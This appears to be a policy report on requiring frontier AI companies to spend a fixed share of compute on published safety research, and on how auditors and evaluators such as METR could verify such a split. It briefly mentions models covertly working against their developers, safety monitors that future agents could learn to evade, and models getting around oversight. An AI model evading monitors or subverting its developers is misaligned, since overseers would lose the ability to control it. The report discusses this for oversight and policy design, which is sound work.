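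Fixed shares have precedents. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) mentions OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute for aligning superintelligence, and a 2024 *Science* article by Yoshua Bengio and others that called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal adds a way to enforce the share without relying on anyone's labels.

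### The 70/25/5 split

Under the proposal, the US government would require frontier AI companies to use, for example, 70 percent of their compute for external inference (running finished models to serve customers) and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. They could use the other 5 percent for capabilities research.

That would be a drastic change. Gan assumes that a frontier company normally puts 50 percent of its compute into capabilities research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. The company would cut capabilities research to 5 percent and raise safety research to 25 percent. It could use the remaining 70 percent to serve customers, so it could keep earning money from chips that it could no longer use for research.

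The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to train on customers' conversations or buy AI-generated data from outside firms, so that customer service doesn't become a source of training data.

The safety floor would start much lower than 25 percent. The AI Futures Project suggests about 5 percent, which would do little harm even if a company in effect spent all of it on capabilities. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the compute seemed to be producing safety progress without much capabilities progress, and then raise the floor. Companies could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety non-profits. The government would test the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and change the required shares if capabilities were advancing too fast.

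The group is confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile from roughly the "Automated Coder" milestone, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members disagree about whether to impose such limits today, but all support a moderate trial now.

### Why publication could replace classification

The AI Futures Project would have auditors check mainly that a company had published its research, so that they would not have to sort it into safety and capabilities. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would pay for the chips and then share the gain with all its competitors.

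Suppose a training experiment costs $10 million. If the company keeps the result secret, its improved model wins customers from rivals and earns an extra $15 million, for a profit of $5 million. If the company has to publish, its rivals improve their models too and few customers switch. It might then earn only an extra $2 million, because everyone's product is slightly better, and lose $8 million on the experiment.

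This argument is weaker for compute that counts towards the floor. The company has to spend that $10 million on published work anyway, so using it for capabilities research costs nothing extra. It would choose between a capabilities experiment worth $2 million to it and a safety study that might be worth less. Publication removes most of the competitive reward for cheating, but a company could still prefer research that improves everyone's products, including its own.

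Some companies may also gain more than others. A training method designed around one company's models will help that company most, and a method that needs 100,000 chips is no use to a start-up. The proposal sets no deadline for publication, and Anthropic's last two rounds of model releases were only 48 days apart. A company that published after three months could use a result in a new model before its rivals read about it.

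Publication would make flagrant cheating easy to spot, since anyone could read the work. Rivals would have the expertise to recognise capabilities research, but they might not report it if they could use the results. A quarter of a frontier company's compute would produce far more code and data than people could read, so AI systems would have to do most of the reading.

A more serious problem is that publication spreads any capability spillover. If a safety project also reveals a cheaper way to train models, publication extends the gain from one company to the whole industry, including companies abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its developers couldn't closely follow American ones. They do this partly through published research. The AI Futures Project is aware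 of this risk and recommends publishing all AI research only as part of an international agreement.

### Exceptions, appeals and unpublished models

By default, a company would publish the results of everything it ran on its safety compute. It would also publish the code, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers who wanted to withhold more could appeal to outside auditors, who would decide case by case. The auditors would see the full records and have instructions to make sure any capabilities progress was published.

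If an agent runs the honesty experiment on a small open model, for example, the company has little to hide. If the agent repeats it on the flagship model, the training code could reveal how the company builds its products, so an auditor might let the company withhold that code and publish only the honesty data and the results. But if the method also made the model better at long coding jobs, the auditor would have to insist that the company publish enough for others to get the same improvement.

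If the company didn't want to publish such an experiment, it would have to run it within its 5 percent for capabilities research, where it would compete for compute with training the next model. Or the company could do its published research on old models and outdated code, which the AI Futures Project recognises as the main drawback of requiring too much openness. Such research might be worth little, given that the agents' best weak-to-strong method showed no significant benefit in Anthropic's production system.

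Some safety results are dangerous to publish, so a compulsory publication rule would need exceptions. These would cover results such as tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and details of a monitor that future agents could learn to evade.

The AI Futures Project's alternative avoids these problems by keeping safety research private while auditors estimate the capability gains it produces. Researchers could use the best models and production code, and rivals at home and abroad would learn nothing. But the auditors would have to make the difficult judgements that publication is meant to avoid, and the company would keep any capability gains the auditors missed.

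A regulator could reasonably use both approaches. Work on open models could count towards the floor once published, while a smaller, audited share could cover experiments on the flagship model. This would be more complicated, but it wouldn't push all the required research onto models that nobody uses any more.

### The effect of spillover on the pace

Gan, an economist, has a formula for how much spillover would weaken such a rule. Let *x* be the share of compute for capabilities research and *s* the share for safety research. Gan's example uses a spillover of 0.2, meaning that five hours of safety compute advance capabilities as much as one hour of capabilities compute. The pace of capabilities progress, compared with normal, is then

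*√[(x + 0.2s) / (0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05)]*

The denominator is the normal amount of effective capabilities compute, which is 50 percent plus a fifth of the 5 percent for safety. With *x* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.25, as in the 70/25/5 split, the result is about 44 percent, compared with 32 percent without spillover. The safety research contributes as much to capabilities as the 5 percent officially allowed for capabilities research.

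The table applies Gan's equations to the 70/25/5 split with other amounts of spillover. The last column shows how long the split would stretch the "takeoff period", which runs from Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan assumes this period would normally last 18 months.

| Spillover | Pace compared with normal | Takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 33 months |
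| 0.1 | 39% | 30 months |
| 0.2 | 44% | 28 months |
| 0.5 | 58% | 25 months |
| 1 (safety compute is as good as capabilities compute) | 74% | 22 months |

The takeoff period grows by less than the change in pace suggests because Gan assumes that the company's total compute doubles every six months. As the total grows, even five percent of it can support a lot of research.

The formula also supports starting with a low floor. If customers received 70 percent of compute, capabilities research 25 percent and safety research 5 percent, the pace would be between 71 and 74 percent of normal, whatever the spillover. Even a badly designed rule would not affect the pace much at that level.

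All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions. Because of the square root, halving the effective compute for capabilities research slows it by only about 29 percent. If progress fell in direct proportion to compute, the 70/25/5 split would reduce the pace to 20 percent of normal with a spillover of 0.2, and to 10 percent without spillover. The normal shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent are also assumed. The spillover value of 0.2 is only an illustration, though it matches the AI Futures Project's assumption that 25 percent for safety would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 percent for capabilities research.

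Safety research would increase by less than the fivefold rise in compute. Gan assumes that half of a company's safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since researchers learn from models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Under these assumptions, raising the share from 5 to 25 percent would make safety knowledge grow about 62 percent faster. If the takeoff period also lasted 28 months instead of 18, the company would accumulate about two and a half times as much safety knowledge. More than half of that increase comes from the larger share, and the rest comes from the extra time.

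The AI Futures Project ran the 70/25/5 split through its own forecasting model, starting at Automated Coder. Most of the extra time came at relatively low capability levels, but the group values it most later. The group would go further than this split. In December, Lifland wrote that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

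### Who should give up the compute

The 70/25/5 split takes all the extra safety compute from capabilities research. Gan asks whether taking it from there involves the smallest sacrifice, or whether customers should give up some compute instead.

An hour of compute moved to safety research does the same direct good wherever it comes from, but the side effects depend on the source. If the compute was serving customers, they get less service now, and better models still arrive on time. If it was used for capabilities research, better models arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one. But people also spend longer exposed to whatever risks the current models pose, and customers wait longer for improvements.

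Where the compute for more safety research should come from depends mainly on what happens to the research chips at the end of the takeoff period, when Gan assumes that the company no longer needs them for capabilities research. If those chips can serve customers at once, finishing early is valuable, and Gan finds that the compute for a modest increase in safety research should come from the customers' share. If the chips are unsuitable or demand is too low, delay harms customers less, and some of the compute should come from capabilities research as well. In the main scenario, the first case applies if customers could then use more than about 64 percent of all compute.

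Other assumptions can reverse this. If capabilities research normally uses more than about 64 percent of compute, cutting its share by one percentage point causes so little delay that it becomes the better source of safety compute in any case. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. Gan therefore thinks Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capabilities research. That is plausible, but the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the share used for research could be below 64 percent.

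Even where capabilities research should be cut, Gan's results don't support cutting it to 5 percent. In the main scenario, its share under the best constant split never falls below about 20 percent, even when the regulator accepts a very large loss of customer services. Gan's regulator treats delay as a harm to customers and allows at most 12 months, whereas the AI Futures Project wants the delay for its own sake. So they disagree largely about the value of delaying powerful AI.

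Gan also estimates how far extra safety research would reduce the risk that humans permanently lose control of AI. The estimates come from an assumed scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes a 75 percent risk at full speed from the AI Futures Project and assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce it to 40 percent. Gan then compares two safety shares that would each require customers to give up 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period. A constant share of about 15 percent would reduce the risk from 75 to 58 percent, and a share that started above a third and gradually fell would reduce it to 51 percent. If the risk at full speed were instead 25 percent, the falling share would reduce it to 14 percent.

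The comparison between the constant and falling shares is more useful than the risk levels. Early safety research helps with every later model, and early compute is less valuable to customers because the models are weaker. A government could combine starting high with the AI Futures Project's plan to start at 5 percent and work up, although the two seem to conflict. Gan's scenario begins at Automated Coder, so the government could test a low floor now and have a high one ready for that milestone. If it began the trial only at Automated Coder, it would do the least safety research when Gan's model suggests it should do the most.

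### A fixed share with unknown spillover

A law would probably set the safety share before anyone knew how well safety research worked. Gan tests how much this matters by choosing one constant split and applying it to 13 possible situations. In some, safety research is less productive than expected or its results apply poorly to stronger models, and in three, safety research also advances capabilities.

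In the ten situations without spillover, the split chosen in advance performs almost as well as one picked with full knowledge, and the risk of catastrophe never differs by more than 0.28 percentage points. With spillover, choosing in advance can raise that risk by 5.9 points even when customers give up only 11.5 percent of services, and by more when they give up a larger share.

Spillover matters so much because, when safety research also advances capabilities, better models arrive sooner and customers lose less. A regulator who knew this would happen could move more compute into safety for the same loss to customers. One who didn't know would have to choose a smaller safety share, in case there was no spillover and customers bore the full loss. The main mistake in Gan's model is therefore doing too little safety research.

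A regulator who mainly wanted to slow capabilities would have the opposite worry. In the table for the 70/25/5 split, the same law could stretch the takeoff period to 33 months if the spillover was zero, but to only 28 if it was 0.2. Both goals are a reason to let regulators adjust the share and to have auditors trace which published safety results end up in production models. Regular capability tests, as in the AI Futures Project's plan, would also help. They could show that models were improving too fast, but not whether safety research was responsible.

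### Thresholds and incentives as an alternative

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes thresholds for risky kinds of automated research instead of a fixed split between safety and capabilities work. Companies that cross a threshold would get incentives to move compute and staff to other work. The thresholds don't exist yet. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, to develop guidelines with companies and outside experts. The guidelines would cover how much human oversight automated research needs, which research directions are less risky, and how to divide resources between capabilities and safety. They would also cover how companies could move researchers and compute and stay commercially viable.

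The AI Futures Project also prefers a risk threshold, if regulators could make it work. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations, and the government would set a limit, perhaps 1 percent a month. A company could then keep advancing if it used a safer but less efficient design, which a fixed compute split wouldn't reward. But assessors could be wrong, or a government could pressure them to punish a company it disliked. A fixed compute split is cruder but depends less on assessors' judgement.

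IFP is more cautious about acting at all, and explicitly does not argue that the automation of AI research justifies moving resources now. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the think tank's report, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they aren't certain the benefits of slowing AI research outweigh the downsides, especially if the government regulates badly. More advanced AI could bring economic growth and new medicines. In August, IFP also noted that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in AI progress. That evidence is already out of date, since an outside evaluator has now found a large speedup at Anthropic, but the concern about bad regulation is harder to dismiss.

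IFP proposes five criteria for any policy adopted soon. The policy should target only research that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and it should be worth having even if the risks prove small. It should not slow the spread of existing AI, put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

The full 70/25/5 split would help existing AI spread, because customers would get more compute. But it is poorly targeted, since it would restrict nearly all capabilities research, however harmless. The losses would also be very large if the risks turned out to be small. It is less clear whether the split would put the US at a disadvantage. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose part of their lead over China if their compute is limited, but probably not all of it. This is partly because each step up in capability takes several times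 more compute, so giving up a large share of compute would set them back less than one might expect.

A minimum safety share of 5 percent, with compulsory publication, would meet the criteria much better. It would leave most capabilities research alone, cost companies little and fund useful safety work even if automated research never became dangerous. Anthropic might need to spend only slightly more than it does now, depending on how much of its current safety research it was willing to publish. IFP's 23 recommendations don't include a minimum safety share, but a small trial would be fairly easy to reconcile with them.

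## External audits and what they can verify

A safety floor binds a company only if outsiders can check how it used its compute. An external audit tests a company's claim against evidence that the company doesn't fully control, as a financial audit does. No one appears to have audited a claim about what research agents work on, but ordinary audit practice, Dean and Larsen's reporting method and the access some evaluators now have suggest how such an audit would work.

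### Auditing a safety-only rule

Suppose a company announces that its research agents did only safety research in March. Auditors first have to turn this into a claim precise enough to test. They need a written definition of safety research, a list of the models the claim covers, and a decision on whether it includes rented chips and agents run by contractors. A workable claim might be that agents used no more than 1 percent of their compute in March on work that the definition classes as capabilities research. Without such a margin, one mislabelled debugging session would make the claim false.

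Next, the auditors get a full list of the company's chips and every job that ran on them, and check that the totals agree. With 100,000 chips, the company had 74.4 million chip-hours available in March. If the job records add up to 69.2 million, the remaining 5.2 million, or 7 percent, should be idle time.

The company wrote both lists, so the auditors compare them with outside records. Purchase orders, leases and cloud bills show how many chips the company had, and electricity use shows whether they were running. An Nvidia H100 draws up to about 700 watts when busy and perhaps 100 when idle. If 7,000 supposedly idle chips were really working, they would use about 4 extra megawatts. A site with 100,000 of these chips might use 140 megawatts, so the extra 3 percent could easily go unnoticed in the site's total bill. Meters on each row of machines would show it clearly.

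The auditors then draw a sample of projects and read the code, data and logs for each. They should choose the sample themselves after the month has ended, because a company that knew the choices in advance could be more careful with those projects. For the honesty experiment, the auditors would check that the training code matched the request and that no later flagship run had used the dataset.

Interviews help with what the records leave out, such as who asked for a project and how they hoped to use the result. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with whistleblowers, and legal protection for them, might be enough to verify a compute split if the penalties for cheating were harsh, though it would prefer auditors with a privileged employee's access. Staff are unlikely to speak freely in front of a manager. In October 2026, METR proposed that AI developers allow private interviews.

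Finally, the auditors publish their conclusion, along with an estimate of its error and a list of what they couldn't check. They will rarely have enough evidence to say "the agents did no capabilities research", which is a much stronger claim than "we found none in the 30 projects we read".

A company could give much of this work to its internal auditors, the employees who check whether other departments follow the rules and who often report to the board. They know the systems and can look into a questionable job the same day, without negotiating for access. But the company pays them and decides how much of their work anyone else sees, so while they can tell executives whether the rule is working, their work gives outsiders little reason to believe the executives. External auditors could still save time by using that work, as long as they repeated some of the checks.

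### Who has access

Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to its models' safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) puts compute and training information in the second group. The company's approach is to show such material to outside evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

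Anthropic has given six METR employees hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague.

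Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. The company has three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The organisations will get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays in publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the four organisations with METR's team at Anthropic.

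| Evaluator | Scope | Limits on publication | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings; no reported power to delay | METR's donors |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Redactions and requested delays; extra limits on what employees say | Unclear; OpenAI supplies tools and compute |
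| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by rewarding successful attempts) | Redactions and requested delays | METR's donors |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Redactions and requested delays; no public results on internal-only models | Unclear; OpenAI supplies tools and compute |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Redactions and requested delays | Unclear |

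The OpenAI projects are short. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research's project involves six people for four months, and Transluce's lasts six weeks. Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but the agreed scope covers one training run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing on what it will cover.

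One of Apollo's terms would be a particular problem in an audit of research tasks. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That helps, but employees' accounts may be the only evidence of a project's purpose.

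Access to employees is also limited. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and the November terms fall short of that.

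None of the announced projects checks whether agents stick to safety tasks or how a company divides its compute. thezvi observes that none of OpenAI's four projects will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo comes closest, because it will assess whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. But that assessment wouldn't catch an agent doing capabilities research on a manager's orders, because the agent isn't subverting its developer.

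METR's team at Anthropic is better placed because it can publish on the company's practices and because Anthropic offers evaluators information about compute that it won't give the public. Neither organisation has announced a check of Anthropic's 6 percent safety share or its 14-day wait for new models. The wait would be a good place to start, since auditors would need to list every job that used the new model during the two weeks but read only those Anthropic had exempted as safety work.

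The evaluators are not fully independent either. Both companies choose who reviews them. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it acknowledges that they provide access and tokens, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An evaluator that criticised a company too harshly could lose both. Goodfire's position is more awkward because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work closer to consulting than to auditing. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

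### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, is the best available example of what outsiders can learn with deep access. It began before the embedded team arrived and is separate from that team. METR set out to measure how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much of any speedup comes from AI, but not how much of the research serves safety.

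The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on METR's review of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The reviewers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff numbers, spending on agents, internal surveys and Anthropic's own analyses, and they held about 15 interviews. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR explaining that the scope was broad, but that the two sides agreed it beforehand and left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share.

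Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analyzing data for the project. That is a sensible way to study a company that wants to know the answer, but auditors checking a rule the company might be breaking would have to extract the data themselves.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had grown before and since October 2025. The result depended on which models METR included and how it did the analysis.

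| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate, which adds newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

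The second row is a good argument for giving auditors inside access. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Nobody outside the company could have included them in an estimate.

METR suggests that the figure in the fourth row may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. The speedup could look larger than it is because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. But METR also notes signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, so the estimate could be too low.

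The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

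Employees gave far higher estimates in informal Slack polls, where users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) made similar objections to a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Auditors of a safety-only rule should likewise use interviews to find projects worth examining and rely on job records for measurements.

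METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone with both versions could have found the understatement, and an auditor would likewise need to compare a public compute report with the records behind it.

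METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted so much of it that readers have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as protecting a "roadmap" to faster progress, and stressed that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. In the statement ETV Bharat carried, he called the decision a trade-off and said Anthropic was still assessing its pros and cons.

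The defence of the redactions is weaker for the size of the speedup than for its causes. KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration. A figure for one area of research might reveal where the gains come from, but a narrower range for the whole company would reveal little more than "about twice" already does.

### From counting chips to judging effects

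An audit of a safety-only rule involves several claims, some much easier to check than others. The table ranks them from easiest to hardest.

| Claim | Best evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The company's total compute | Purchases, leases, cloud bills and electricity meters | Chips that nobody listed |
| Whether chips were training models or serving customers | Customer bills, network traffic, and cloud and chip-level records | Some training looks like serving customers |
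| Whether each task has the right label | Job records, code, datasets and a written definition | Borderline projects |
| The purpose of a task | Requests, agents' plans, transcripts and private interviews | People may have several purposes, or hide one |
| The effect on capabilities | Controlled experiments, and tracing results into later models | The effect may not appear for months |

A cloud provider can help auditors check the first two claims. It bills for chips by the hour, so it has its own record of what the company rented, and it can measure how much data moves in and out of the machines without reading that data. A company that owns its data centres has no such outside record, so auditors would have to depend more on suppliers, meters and site visits.

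Chip records can show how busy the chips are, how much memory they use and how much data they exchange. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and exchange a lot of data, but little of it leaves the data center. Running a model for customers involves many separate requests from outside, and traffic usually rises and falls over the day.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell from a chip's activity whether it is training a model or answering customers, because the model has to produce enormous numbers of answers before the company trains on the best ones. Auditors could compare the number of tokens the company claims to have served with its customer bills, but free users have no bills.

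Chip-level records do not help auditors verify the other claims, because a safety experiment and a capabilities project can use chips in the same way. Auditors have to read the code and data to tell them apart.

An auditor can often tell from code and data whether a label is right if its definition refers to things the auditor can see, such as training a production model on coding tasks. Purpose is harder to check. The person who requested the honesty experiment may have wanted fewer false claims and also known that customers would like the result. If the product manager who paid for the chips cared only about customers, the auditor has to decide whose purpose counts.

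To measure the effect on capabilities, the auditor could train two copies of a small model, one with the safety team's method and one without, and test both on thousands of questions. This would give good evidence about the small model, but the result may not hold for a frontier model, as the weak-to-strong study showed. The auditor could instead check whether the whole company's progress slowed after the rule took effect, but such measurements are too uncertain to isolate the contribution of one safety project. METR had eleven weeks of deep access and still couldn't rule out a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

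The ranking matters most to whoever writes the rule. A ban on "research that advances capabilities" requires auditors to verify the hardest claim in the table. For a cap on compute for listed activities, such as training production models and generating data for them, auditors need to verify only the first three claims. For a model lag with no exemption for safety work, they need to verify even less. These narrower rules miss some capability spillover, but a company can't easily dispute whether it broke them.

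### How much a sample of 30 projects can show

An auditor could read in full the 30 non-capabilities projects that Dean and Larsen would sample in proportion to compute. Assume for simplicity that all the declared non-capabilities compute is supposed to be safety research. Let *m* be the share of it that the company has mislabelled, whether in one large project or a hundred small ones. Let *r* be the chance that the auditor recognises a mislabelled project on reading it. The chance of catching at least one case in *n* draws is

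*1 − (1 − rm)ⁿ*

If 10 percent of the compute is mislabelled and the auditor recognises every case, the auditor has a 96 percent chance of catching at least one in a sample of 30. If the auditor recognises only half the cases, the chance falls to 79 percent. The table also gives the chances for larger samples.

| Mislabelled share and recognition rate | 30 projects | 150 projects | 300 projects |
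|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, auditor recognises all | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10%, auditor recognises half | 79% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2%, auditor recognises all | 45% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 2%, auditor recognises half | 26% | 78% | 95% |

A sample of 30 projects can reveal widespread mislabelling but may miss a small amount. If auditors find no mislabelling in the sample, they can be 95 percent confident only that less than about 10 percent of the compute is mislabelled, even if they never miss a case. If reading a project takes one person a day, a team of six could read 30 projects in a week and 150 in five weeks. Auditing the smaller sample every fortnight and the larger one every six months seems feasible.

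Repeating the audit helps less than the formula suggests if the auditor keeps making the same mistake. The formula assumes that each failure to recognise a case is due to chance, so the next reading might succeed. But if an auditor wrongly believes that all work on reward gaming is safety research, more samples won't correct that. Using two auditors with different backgrounds would help more than having the same auditor take a second sample.

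One mislabelled project in a sample of 30 also doesn't prove that the company is cheating. That result is consistent with a mislabelled share anywhere from almost nothing to about 17 percent. The auditor should sample more projects from the same team or type of work before accusing anyone.

The sample also covers only compute that the company declared as safety research. It would miss any capabilities work that the company recorded as customer service or idle time, or ran on someone else's chips. Auditors would need to sample the other categories too, and use outside records to find unlisted chips.

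### What the 6 percent error means

Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a company under a binding limit would have much more reason to look for loopholes. They list seven kinds of attack on the method.

Auditors can't verify compliance by asking executives to sign a statement, because even honest executives might not know that a group inside the company is breaking the rule.

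Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, an audit could limit the gap between a company's disclosed compute split and its actual one to about 6 percent, even under heavy pressure. This probably means six percentage points of all compute, since the disclosure divides up all compute. If so, a company that reports using 20 percent of its compute for capabilities research might really be using 26 percent. The 6 percent figure is their estimate of what a well-designed system could achieve, and nobody has yet tested it in an audit.

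The effect of an error that size depends on how strict the rule is. In Gan's model of AI progress, the pace rises with the square root of the compute used for capabilities research. The table applies this relationship to three limits, leaving out spillover from safety research and assuming that capabilities research normally uses 50 percent of compute.

| Permitted capabilities share | True share with 6 hidden points | Pace if the company complies | Pace with the hidden compute |
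|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 63% of normal | 72% of normal |
| 5% | 11% | 32% of normal | 47% of normal |
| 0% | 6% | Stopped | 35% of normal |

An audit this accurate would be good enough for a moderate cap. But under a complete ban, a company that hid six points of compute could still advance at about a third of its normal pace while its rivals stood still. So the stricter the limit, the more accurate the audit has to be, and the more a company gains from evading it. A government that wanted a near-total stop would do better to verify that chips were switched off or serving customers, as in the AI Futures Project's temporary pause, because those claims are among the easiest to check.

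The figure also assumes that auditors and companies agree on the definition of capabilities research, and better records won't settle a dispute about that.

### Assurance and secrecy

Auditors need to see a company's secrets, and each person who sees them could leak them. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. METR's team works under binding agreements, and even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

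An evaluator that works at several companies can notice that one of them uses an unusually generous definition of safety research, but it loses much of that advantage if its teams are kept separate and can't talk to one another. The companies could partly fix this by agreeing to let evaluators share definitions and labelled examples, which would reveal far less than architecture or training data.

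Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the government, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Government auditors would have more authority to demand access, but a government could misuse what they learned or lack the expertise to understand it.

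An audit of the compute split would need far less redaction than METR's assessment of acceleration did. To explain why Anthropic's research had sped up, METR had to discuss methods that Anthropic wants to hide. An auditor of the split could publish a finding such as "between 4 and 8 percent of research compute went to safety" without describing any experiments. The auditor would still need to see the experiments, so the company would have to trust the auditor with information it keeps from the public.

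Readers can't check such a verdict, but a second auditor could. The AI Futures Project proposes giving several risk assessors employee-level access to each company and combining their estimates. To check a compute split, the second auditor could work on the company's premises, draw a new sample and take away only its conclusions. Agreement between the two auditors would be useful evidence if neither had seen the other's results first.

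If the disagreement concerned redacted evidence, someone with legal authority might have to read the full version. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena METR's unredacted report and whatever else Anthropic knows about the pace of its research. Legislators could also use a subpoena to question employees directly, avoiding the rule that evaluators can't quote them without the company's confirmation. But a subpoena would be a slow way to check a fortnightly report, and a leak from a public hearing could give rivals the details Anthropic removed.

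## Legal duties that reach AI used inside a company

Outside evaluators can see a company's internal records only if the company allows it, but laws in California, New York and the European Union require companies to assess and report some of the risks of models they use internally. None of these laws limits which research tasks agents may do or requires a company to publish how it divides its compute. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, does neither. A company can therefore use all its agents for capabilities research and still comply with the laws and the accord, as long as it files the required documents and follows its own safety framework.

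### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first US law of its kind. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). New York's version is the RAISE Act, whose current text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

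Both laws put their main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the risks of internal use, including a model getting around oversight, and how the company reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally".

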